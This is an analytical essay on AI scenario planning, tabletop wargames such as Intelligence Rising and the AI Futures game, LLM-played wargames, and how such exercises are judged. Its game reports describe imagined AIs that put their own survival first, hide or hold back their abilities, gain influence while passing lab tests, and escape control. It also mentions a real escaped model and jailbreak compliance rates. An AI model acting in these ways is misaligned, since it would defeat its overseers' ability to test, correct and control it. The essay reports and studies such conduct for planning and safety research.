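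Some of these results follow directly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first, so they can't count the companies' lead as a discovery about the world. The limit of two policy actions a turn also makes it hard for a government to keep up with a growing list of concerns. The games also can't show that cooperation is necessary, because the designers wrote the conditions under which everybody loses.

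The rules let governments act early, but the players mostly didn't, even though at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or AI policy or were training to. This is the more useful finding, though it is still weak evidence about real governments, which have permanent staff and more than an afternoon to think.

The rules also rely on assumptions about the AI industry, which can go out of date. In 2019 the designers thought that talent would concentrate power in one company, because many leading researchers were joining DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and others then caught up, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues now see computing power as the dominant factor. A player in an early game would have learned to compete for the wrong resource, or at least a less important one.

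Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The three game masters had helped to design the game and wrote up the results themselves. They regularly compared notes, so their accounts are not independent. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied more on memory for the rest. They found players largely by word of mouth, among people already interested in AI risk. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on that risk.

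### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project developed its strategy game, which it calls a tabletop exercise, alongside *AI 2027*. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a local session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that begins in January 2028, just after a leading American company has built an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. Players play the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months, and the session takes three to four hours. A full session of eight turns therefore covers eight months to two years.

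The game master, called "Reality", plays everyone else and rules on any move that a player disputes. When the outcome is uncertain, Reality rolls dice. Players have come from universities, technology and public policy, according to Wikipedia's article *AI Futures Project*.

Intelligence Rising has no AI player, so its game masters decide how safe an advanced system turns out to be. In the AI Futures game, one player plays the AI and draws its goals at random from a range that includes good, bad and mixed ones, and the other players don't know the result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people, one of whom played the entire AI safety community. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that his dice gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

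Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence. A real one would probably make better plans than his, so a win for the humans is weak evidence that they would be safe. A win for the AI is stronger evidence of danger, provided the game master hasn't given it powers a real one wouldn't have.

Hidden goals produce situations that an organiser might never write into a crisis discussion. In one game, the Western AI had good goals but deliberately held back its abilities and said so. This horrified the other Western players, who took it as a sign of bad goals. In another, all the AIs had bad goals and refused to build more powerful successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. In a third, an American AI stopped improving itself until people it trusted were running the lab. These games show that an AI might have reasons to slow down, but not how often it would, since each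 example depends on how one person imagined being an AI.

### When one government is cautious

One player has described two AI Futures games. In the first, the American government was competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily after it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one instead, and the AIs won easily, with the labs, Europe and the safety community behaving as the players expected them to in reality.

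The player's explanation is that the two governments would lose different things if talks failed. Suppose control of the future is worth 100 points, and America, which has more computing power, would win a race four times out of five. Racing is then worth 80 points to America and 20 to China. If America offers China 30 points to stop, China should accept, even if it sees no danger in AI. If China offers America 50, America should refuse unless it believes there is more than about a 38 per cent chance that AI would take over during a race and leave both countries with nothing (80 × 0.62 is about 50). In the second game, the American players were playing a government that didn't take the danger that seriously.

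China had trouble finding allies too. In the first game it made a counterproposal to the American deal, but even Brazil, an economic partner, was afraid to oppose the US by backing it. Under the usual rules, the game master answers for countries that nobody plays, so Brazil's refusal may have reflected one person's opinion of Brazilian foreign policy. A game master who thought a group of middle powers would welcome a Chinese offer could have put China in a stronger position.

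The set-up also mattered. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up or build a coalition. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively. The organisers also ran each version only once. The player's argument about bargaining power is convincing without the games, but to learn whether China's position is really so hopeless, the organisers would have to play the second version many times, with earlier starting dates and different game masters.

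The second game also exposed a problem that doesn't depend on who governs. Its AI wanted power but would only seek it within certain ethical limits. The labs tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would never have committed, so they found nothing wrong. The AIs then advised everyone who mattered and used every conflict between people to advance their own goals. Even a lab that doesn't accept the rest of the story could check whether its own tests would detect a model that sought influence without flagrant misbehaviour.

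At one point in the game, missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power with them. This immediately made Taiwan more important, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds four a month, a month's output is 4 per cent of the total. If missiles destroy 60 units, the same output is 10 per cent of the remaining 40. People can easily miss this kind of consequence in a discussion, but are much less likely to in a game, because the players representing China or America will want those chips on the next turn.

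One reader of the player's account thought a handful of AI characters was too few, expecting thousands or millions of AIs whose goals came mostly from their instructions. A participant replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed, and that the five largest groups of AIs in the game had controlled about 90 per cent of it. That simplification is reasonable if a few companies stay far ahead, but it was an assumption the organisers made before play began.

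### The game master's beliefs

Suppose two game masters run ten games each, and in all twenty a team releases an advanced system after hurried safety checks. The first thinks such a system would cause a catastrophe eight times in ten, and the second thinks one time in ten. The first will report about eight catastrophes and the second about one, although the players behaved identically. Rolling dice doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which rolls mean catastrophe.

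Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their game masters differed on how safe an advanced AI turned out to be and on what happened when a government tried to nationalise a company. The game master can also steer the players. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Gruetzemacher, who ran it, told the American team that its ban on chip exports had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. When no team spent anything on safety research, he warned that a catastrophe was only a matter of time, but said the world might stand a chance if the teams worked together.

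The players kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone with nanotechnology. Players who ignore such a strong hint show something about how hard it is to trust a rival. But the game master chose extinction, and a different one could have had the model briefly disrupt the banks instead. TIME notes that the designers' view of AGI, as coming soon and probably dangerous, is "baked into the game's rules". Gruetzemacher told the magazine he hoped players would leave with a more "visceral" sense of how fast things can go wrong. He was running the game to persuade them, so it would be a mistake to treat its ending as a forecast.

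Avin and colleagues rely on the debrief to correct for the game master's biases. They reveal anything still hidden, then ask players to record any rulings they disagreed with. This helps, but too late to change the game. In another format, the matrix game, players give reasons why a move would or wouldn't succeed before anyone rules on it. Large war games often appoint a separate group of referees, the white cell. A small organiser could also have the game master write down the odds before each roll, so that readers who disagree can see what difference their own odds would have made.

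The US government has played games of this kind in secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials began meeting in the White House Situation Room in 2022 to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. They tried to anticipate what America and China would do, and played out each side's moves against the other under different circumstances. The details are classified, so outsiders can't tell whose beliefs decided the results.

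### Long games and short ones

Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish tabletop games like their own from quick decision games and full-scale war games. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players answer questions about a situation, and their answers usually don't change it. A full-scale war game can last for days and take a year to plan. Sessions of their tabletop game averaged about four and a half hours. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge centre CSER, the tabletop game now has five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

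The AI Futures game can run to more than six hours. A player who had also tried a similar 90-minute game thought the shorter one taught about as much. This is plausible for a newcomer, who will probably see within a turn or two why rivals race and distrust each other. The extra hours are more useful to someone testing a plan. At half an hour a turn, a treaty signed in the first turn has to survive eleven more turns in a six-hour game, but only two in a 90-minute one. Since Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that agreements tended to run into trouble later, the short game would make treaties look better than they are.

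The same player complained that in both games the game master had to make hasty rulings on complicated plans. A longer game doesn't fix this, because it brings more plans to rule on. Meeting in person may help. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that when games were played online, players were more easily distracted by email and less inventive, and game masters had more trouble following what was happening.

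### Language models as players

AI models can fill any role in such a game, including game master. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program in which each player is a language model that receives a description of its character and the story so far, then writes its plan in ordinary prose. Another model, acting as game master, combines the plans into an account of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen found that the game master would add events nobody had ordered, such as riots, if they added the instruction "Include unexpected consequences." They argue that the method works because models tend to make things up, which is a fault in other uses. This tendency also causes some of the failures, such as when the game master invents plans that no player proposed.

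The program was tested on a crisis between two fictional countries that both wanted the same province. Each leader was either a dove, told to avoid war no matter what, or a hawk, told to pursue a national goal even if that meant starting a war. In 20 runs of each pairing, two doves ended up in armed conflict once, a dove and a hawk four times, and two hawks 14 times.

The gap between 4 and 14 is very unlikely to be chance. If the 18 conflicts had fallen at random across the 40 runs, one group would have had as few as four less than once in 500 tries. The gap between 1 and 4 is too small to mean much, since chance would produce one that large about one time in six. The result is less surprising than it looks, because Hogan and Brennen had told the hawks that war was acceptable, so the runs show that the models followed their instructions. That was still a new finding, because an earlier study,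 in which a model chose from prewritten options, had found models "inadequate at accounting for player backgrounds".

Hogan and Brennen didn't compare the models with experienced officials, and they caution against relying heavily on the raw percentages. Such a comparison would have to cover the spread of choices as well as the most common one. If eight of ten experts would blockade a port and two would negotiate, a model that always chooses a blockade matches the majority but misses the option that might have ended the crisis. Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a war game would not capture how weird people are.

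In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. They say nobody knows yet what makes AI players escalate, and that researchers should find out. Hogan and Brennen's hawks suggest looking at the wording of the instructions, but a model's training could matter too, and so could the model that rules on the moves. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) mentions a recent Marine Corps tournament that set people against AI. A tournament can show which side wins, but an AI could win without playing the way a Chinese general would.

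The models do make it practical to run a game many times. Snow Globe finished a simulated exercise about an AI accident in under a minute, where a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more. At that speed, 43 games would take less than 45 minutes instead of four years. The repetition doesn't help the players, because people don't learn to handle a crisis by reading a transcript. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in a CIA journal about the program, favours people and AI working together over full automation. The program lets a person play against an AI opponent or lead a team of AI advisers with different characters.

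Repetition would be most useful for the problem that human games handle worst, which is separating the effects of players' decisions from those of the game master's assumptions. An organiser could give the moves from one human session to a model acting as game master and have it rule on them hundreds of times, first assuming that hurried safety work usually fails and then assuming that it usually succeeds. If the humans lose under both assumptions, the players' decisions are to blame.

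## Judging what the methods find and what they miss

RAND, CSIS and the people who run Intelligence Rising have published accounts of what their players did and learned, but these accounts don't show whether anyone handled a real event better afterwards. To find that out, an organiser has to define success and then measure it.

### Four measures of success

A lab that spends a day playing out the theft of one of its models could judge the exercise in several ways. Its managers could wait to see whether real thieves take the route the players imagined, which tests accuracy. They could check whether the lab makes better decisions afterward, for example about who may copy a model's files. They could ask the security staff before and after the exercise how long a theft would go unnoticed, to see whether their beliefs changed. Or they could stage a fake theft without warning some months later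 and time the response.

An exercise can change people's beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running Intelligence Rising made them much more worried about a race to advanced AI, and especially about a race that leads to military conflict. But they also wrote the game's rules, so the change is no evidence that their new beliefs are more accurate.

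Response time is the easiest of the four to measure. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an escaped model in September 2026, and monthly surprise drills would soon show whether that time was falling. Accuracy is the hardest, because planners in Shell's tradition never claim that any one scenario will happen.

### Why organisers hand out feedback forms

Public health agencies have published far more evaluations of their exercises than AI labs have, so their evaluations are the best evidence of what organisers measure. De Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues (2020), in *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, found 62 evaluations of public health courses and exercises. Forty-five measured how participants reacted and 45 measured what they learned (many did both). Only nine looked at whether anyone worked differently afterwards, and four at whether the organisation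 changed. Evaluations often measured learning by asking participants to rate their own skills, so the usual evaluation collects participants' opinions of the exercise or of themselves.

*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes an exercise that shows how little such opinions can prove. In Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of the participants who filled in the form agreed that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency". They may have been right, but an exercise that gave them a false sense of security would have produced the same figure. The comments from Lebanon were more useful, because participants there said the country needed more tangible pandemic plans.

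Feedback forms are cheap, and people fill them in before they leave the room. Organisers who need money for the next exercise also have little reason to look for evidence that the last one failed. But the main difficulty is that real emergencies are too rare to test whether exercises work. Suppose exercises cut the chance that an organisation bungles its response from 50 to 40 per cent, which would be a large benefit. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 390 emergencies at organisations that had held exercises and as many at ones that hadn't, and there will never be that many AI crises to compare.

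Companies add to the problem by keeping their planning secret. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes a literature full of apparent success stories, with few rigorous attempts to check them. Accounts of failure are rare enough that Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, had to compare their successful case with a failure reported six years earlier.

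### What scenarios do to people's confidence

Consultants often promise that scenarios cure overconfidence. A manager may, for example, say she is 90 per cent sure that next year's profit margin will fall between 8 and 10 per cent. If such forecasts are right only half the time, managers should give wider ranges.

In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students for ranges of this kind, covering figures such as profit margins and market shares, before and after they worked with scenarios. The ranges grew wider. He suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because the conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story too believable and so leads people to take seriously an outcome they had ruled out.

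Schoemaker had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek had one in 1996 and got the opposite result, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Psychology undergraduates forecast such things as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. The results may differ because these students knew less about murder rates than Schoemaker's did about profit margins, but two experiments on students aren't enough to tell.

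The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from political experts for almost twenty years, tried a scenario exercise on some of them. One question, asked around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, was whether Canada would break up. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100 per cent, as they should. The experts then considered many specific paths, with different election results, referendum results and levels of bitterness. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the total rose to 158 per cent on average. It reached 209 per cent among the "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and were normally his best forecasters.

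Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100 per cent doesn't correct the inflation caused by imagining scenarios. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 75 per cent chance of staying whole and a 25 per cent chance of breaking up. She then imagines several paths to a break-up, whose chances add up to 83 per cent, and leaves staying whole at 75. When she scales the total of 158 back to 100, break-up has a chance of about 53 per cent, more than double her first estimate. In Tetlock's exercise, Collins says, the foxes' accuracy fell to that of the "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea. Foxes who specialised in the subject did worst, according to Econlib (2006).

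Canada did not split, but if it had, the same inflated figures would have looked like foresight, so one country is weak evidence about accuracy. The totals are wrong whatever happened to Canada, though, and anyone listing ways that AI could escape human control should expect the same inflation.

Tetlock later helped to test whether a warning would keep people's probabilities from adding up to more than 100 per cent. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to a course on scenarios, a course on probability or no training. The 45-minute scenario course taught forecasters to imagine more futures but also to avoid this error. The probability course taught them to look up how often similar things had happened and to average several estimates.

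Both courses improved accuracy slightly over the following months, the probability course more than the scenario course. Mellers and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2. Among people working alone, first-week forecasts scored 0.44 without training and 0.41 after the scenario course, which is like raising the chance given to the right answer on a yes-or-no question from 53 to 55 per cent. In the middle weeks of a question, the scenario group did no better than the untrained group (both scored 0.40), while the probability group scored 0.36. Only the probability course continued into the tournament's second year.

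### Whether people decide better

The best evidence on how scenarios affect decisions comes from Phadnis and colleagues, because they studied professionals with a real problem. They ran workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose among roads, ports and railway lines meant to last for decades. The experts included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each judged the investments before seeing any scenario, after spending a morning on one, and after hearing about all of them.

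At an ocean port, experts changed about 70 per cent of their judgements after seeing all the scenarios, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. The direction of the changes depended on which scenario they had worked on in the morning. When an expert's group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the judgements that changed became more favourable, against an average of 47 per cent. Phadnis and colleagues had assigned experts to scenarios at random, so the difference did not come from optimists choosing the more favourable scenario. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes a similar effect at an earlier stage, when scenarios are being written. Managers and students who were shown a true but one-sided picture of the business environment wrote very different scenarios.

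In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from naming specific projects at once to setting money aside and deciding later. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Wack would have wanted this effect, but there was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect, and the experts didn't have to answer for their recommendations. Flexibility also isn't always better, since it would be a mistake to put off funding repairs to a bridge that is about to fall down.

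Laboratory studies are more controlled but less like real corporate planning. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as a loss or a gain. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated decision quality themselves, so this result is close to a satisfaction score.

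In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), players ran a simulated business whose successful strategy stopped working, so they had to change course to succeed. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and so to switch to the winning one. The effect was weaker among players who had done very well with the old strategy. That is discouraging for AI labs whose current strategy has made them rich, since they have the most to lose from a change of course.

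Evidence from whole companies is weaker still. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that firms that used scenario planning grew faster and earned more on their capital. But Phadnis and colleagues note that strong firms may simply have more time and money to spend on scenarios. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, a comparison without random assignment, found no significant change in participants' views of their organisation's agility. Scenarios evidently change people's minds, often towards keeping options open, but nobody has shown that organisations that use them end up better off.

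### Acting out a dispute

Role-play has a better record at predicting what people will do in a conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, took eight real disputes, disguised the names, and gave people a short list of possible outcomes for each. Some students, and experts in game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice), predicted the outcome by thinking about it. Other students role-played the people involved until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their prediction. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

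| Dispute | Guessing | Students thinking | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A takeover bid for an American telephone company, 2001 | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Dutch artists seeking public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Average of all eight disputes | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

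Acting out the dispute worked better than asking game theorists in all eight cases. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Game theorists with more experience did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on the problem.

Imagining the other side's position isn't enough. In a later study, *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to consider each party's position before making predictions about nine conflicts. Naval postgraduate students got 31 per cent right and second-year undergraduates 33 per cent, against 28 per cent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts got 60 per cent. Acting them out plausibly works better because an offer provokes a reply, which provokes another, and few people can follow such a chain in their heads.

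These results come from one small group of researchers, and every dispute came with a short list of possible endings that included the real one. Nobody can give the players of Intelligence Rising such a list for the next ten years of AI. The method suits narrower questions, such as whether a rival lab would accept a particular proposal for a joint pause. A lab could run that session ten times in a week and count how often the rival accepts.

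Language models could play the parts more cheaply still, if they behaved like people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with human experts in a war game about a crisis with China. People and models mostly responded in the same way to changes in the scenario, but the actions they chose differed more. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but the two newer ones were less like the human players than GPT-3.5 was, so there is no reason to assume that today's models have closed the gap.

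### What exercises find

There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that exercises uncover faults in plans. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) say that earlier research supports this claim, but that research on how exercises affect performance in real emergencies is underdeveloped. Most of the 15 studies they reviewed drew on the reflections of the people who had designed the exercise, and only two gave enough information to satisfy every item on a standard quality checklist.

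The claim still deserves some trust because people can check this kind of finding the next morning. For example, if players discover that nobody has the home number of the engineer who can shut down a model, someone can look for it.

Unclear authority, missing contacts and missing information all turn up often, as the FlowGPT exercise and CISA's first one showed.

Interviews and workshops are better than crisis games at exposing unstated assumptions. At Fazer, 20 senior staff spent two days working through eight of the 15 assumptions that managers had listed. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the company had thought of climate change mainly as a reason to cut its emissions, but afterwards it was making projections of where its crops would grow. These projections are better evidence of change than a feeling of being better prepared, because their existence can be checked.

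Exercises also reveal conflicts between plans that look sound on their own. *Use of simulation models when developing and testing hospital evacuation plans* reports a tabletop test in which participants found shortcomings in the hospital's existing plans. Two wards might each have a sensible plan but rely on the same lift. RAND's players made a similar mistake when they planned to coordinate their response over networks that the rogue AI had probably entered.

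An organiser can estimate how many faults an exercise missed with a method biologists use to count fish. For example, two groups play the same scenario separately. The first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, the total is about 20. The groups found 16 between them, so they missed about four.

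That estimate is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that every fault is equally easy to spot. If neither group includes anyone from an AI lab, both will miss the same faults, and the estimate will leave them out.

### What exercises miss

Tabletop exercises have little room for slow change. The studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed included a set of 31 tabletop exercises, each lasting between two and eight hours. The events that organisers introduce during play don't include gradual changes, such as a small drop each year in the number of junior staff who learn to do the work without AI. A scenario set that covers twenty years has room for such a change, but its writers can still miss it. Shell's later scenarios underestimated the rise of China, even though it took decades and was plainly visible.

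People also find it hard to play, or believe in, a world they don't know. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players couldn't easily switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. Playing a Chinese party leader must be harder, and playing an AI harder still. In Phadnis and colleagues' port study, experts changed 71 per cent of all their judgements after working with one scenario, but only 37 per cent of those they had been certain of. This may be sensible, since some of them will have been right, but it means that a scenario has least effect on the people who are surest it can't happen.

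Fear and self-interest are missing too, although this may matter less than it seems. The students who acted out the quarrel over the Euphrates weren't afraid of a war, and they still predicted the outcome nine times out of ten. But their task was to choose between positions. In a tabletop exercise, a manager may be asked whether she would stop a training run. She loses nothing by saying yes, but stopping a real run could lose the company a product launch and her a bonus.

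Organisations rarely include their own failings in their scenarios. Brannen's four futures, which OpenAI published, include no accident at an American lab. The FlowGPT exercise is a useful exception, because the cabinet in it had funded the company that caused the trouble.

Finally, an exercise can't show how often something happens, because the organisers decide that it will. Players who spend four hours in a simulated cyberattack remember it vividly and may overrate its chances, as Tetlock's experts did. The remedy, taught in Mellers and colleagues' probability course, is to look up how often similar events have happened. Someone should do this separately, preferably before the exercise.

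### Two events of 2026

Another test of published scenarios is whether they contained anything like what happened next. A long scenario makes hundreds of claims, so a generous reader will find a match for almost any event. A strict test should require a match on who acted, against whom, by what means and why.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, examined the evidence for that leap in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

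*AI 2027*, published a year earlier, contains something close. In the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, could probably hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. The company decides not to release it yet. *AI 2027* puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, and adds that OpenBrain really wants the model for its own research. The scenario got the actor and the decision right and the reason nearly right, but the real event came nine months earlier than the date in the story.

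AI 2027 was wrong about what the lab would do after holding back its model. In the scenario, only a small circle at OpenBrain, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do, whereas Anthropic announced its model's abilities and gave it to other organisations. The correct prediction that a lab would hold back a model is also less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Anyone who had looked up how labs behave would have thought another such decision likely.

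The second event is a harder test. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes this in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Brannen's set appeared about six months before the order. It treats export controls as a way to keep chips from China, and none of its four futures includes Washington stopping an American lab from selling its own model. *AI 2027* comes closer. In its slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to shut down the advanced projects of five trailing American companies so that most of their computing power can be sold to OpenBrain, the leader. *AI 2027* anticipated the government using emergency powers on American labs, but not on one of the strongest.

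Intelligence Rising did worse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve patterns from their 43 games. According to three of these patterns, American companies side with the American government, governments usually get companies to cooperate by nationalising them or forming partnerships with them, and government policy is slow and mostly reactive. The June order was reactive but not slow. It came three days after Anthropic launched a model of the same class as Mythos for general use. None of the twelve patterns involves a department using a law it already has. The format may explain this, since a team with two policy actions a turn will tend to use them on something grand.

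The FlowGPT exercise is the closest in theme, since it has a government move against a company it had called a strategic asset. But RAND Europe also published it in 2026, so it is a weak test of foresight.

A lab could have prepared for the order without predicting it. Its customers lost access to their best model for 19 days, which a security flaw, a court ruling or a fire could also have caused. A lab that had planned for any of these would have known whom to tell and which older model to offer. It is therefore more useful to check whether a set of scenarios includes the consequence than whether it includes the cause.

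Planners can overlook a cause of disruption even after it has happened. The executives Curi wrote about in October were preparing mostly for action by Congress, although four months earlier the government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market without a vote.

### A checklist for a finished exercise

Someone who wasn't in the room should be able to answer these questions from the organisers' records.

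- What decision or plan was the exercise meant to test, and did the organisers write that down beforehand?
- Which results did the rules, the briefing or the game master make almost certain?
- Who was absent that could have refused to cooperate?
- Does the report separate what players did from what the organisers concluded, and say how many groups did it?
- Did the story include a failure by the organisation that paid for it?
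- Has anyone estimated how likely the event is from past cases, without relying on the players' impressions?
- Three months later, what has a named person done differently, and has anyone repeated the drill and timed it?

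## Checking who chose the futures considered

A lab can score its strategies carefully, drill its staff and still choose badly if its scenarios leave out an important future. For the invented lab with three strategies, dropping one future moved the strategy of slowing down from first choice to last. Before the writing starts, somebody settles the question, the actors, the time span and the uncertainties. Together these form the scenario frame, which determines which futures can appear.

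### Five places where people set the frame

Suppose the baker's landlord offers to pay for her scenarios. The consultant he hires writes four, covering expensive and cheap flour, with and without the supermarket. In all four she still rents the shop. The consultant has not lied, but the landlord asked how a bakery would fare on that street, so no scenario has her moving to a cheaper unit across town.

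Whoever pays for a scenario exercise usually sets its question, so a reader should ask whether any of the futures considered would cost the payer money.

The causes that come to mind depend on who writes the scenarios. Engineers tend to think of technical failures, and diplomats of broken treaties. Readers can check whether any of the writers started out disagreeing with the conclusion.

It matters who chose the futures, because people defend their own interests better than others who have to imagine them. A reader can check whether the participants included anyone who would have to cooperate in these futures or would suffer in them.

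Most scenarios also let only a few actors make decisions and treat everyone else's behavior as part of the background. Smith and colleagues at RAND had their players act as a committee of the US National Security Council, so the players could debate only what the United States should do and learned of everything else as news. Readers can check for this by asking who in the scenario can only react.

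Finally, the publisher can drop a scenario, delay it or time its release. Outsiders can check what else was happening the week the scenarios came out, but they often can't find out until years later which ones were withheld.

### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two versions of the contest between American and Chinese AI. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. It thinks computing power matters most in developing it, and that democracies have far more computing power. According to an analysis it cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

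Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind, and Anthropic gives two reasons. Chinese labs still get American chips, by smuggling them or by renting time on them in South-East Asian data centres. American export law doesn't stop the renting because it covers chip sales, not remote use. Chinese labs also "distil" American models, training their own models on answers they collect from the stronger ones through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic wants Washington to close both routes and to promote American AI abroad.

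In the first scenario, Washington does all this. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, democracies set the rules, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate on safety. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models nearly match American ones, China puts them to work faster, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for caring who leads in AI. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and powerful AI may remove that need. A close race would also push American and Chinese labs to release models before checking them properly. Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese labs already check less. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year, and in an American government test a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly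 malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Much of this is specific enough to dispute. Anthropic says openly that the scenarios illustrate how policy today could shape 2028, and it lists the policies it wants.

The two futures differ in whether Washington takes Anthropic's advice. Planners normally build scenarios around forces the decision maker can't control, but these are built around the decision itself. The two futures can't test the policy, because it succeeds in the only one where Washington tries it. A proper test would include futures in which Washington closes every loophole and regrets it, or finds that it made little difference.

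| A future the paper leaves out | What tighter chip controls would do there |
|---|---|
| A leading American lab loses control of its best model | A two-year lead over China doesn't prevent the accident, though it might leave more time to recover |
| America and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | The lead might persuade China to sign, or the controls might persuade it not to |
| China builds its own advanced chips sooner because it can't buy American ones | The lead is large in 2028 and then shrinks, and Washington has less left to withhold |
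| AI takes a decade or more to change armies and economies | America pays the price of the controls early and gains little from a lead in 2028 |
| An American government or company uses AI to escape its own voters | The lead makes it harder for anyone abroad to resist |

The last row comes from an argument already inside the paper. Ball, at OpenAI, applied the same point to democracies.

Anthropic's safety argument also leaves out the race among American labs. In its first scenario, the few labs that lead the world are all American. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that those labs were already close together in 2025. If close competition makes labs careless, a two-year lead over China does not reduce the competition among them.

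Events soon tested the paper's framing. Four weeks after it appeared, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which Anthropic wanted used against China, to Anthropic's own models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that developers must slow down. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Amodei also wanted democracies to agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

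Anthropic hadn't abandoned its May policy, since its head of public policy called again after the essay for a block on sales of the most advanced chips to China. A company is entitled to change its mind when the facts change, but neither of Anthropic's scenarios allowed for a 2026 in which its own chief executive asked the industry to slow down.

### Critics and defenders

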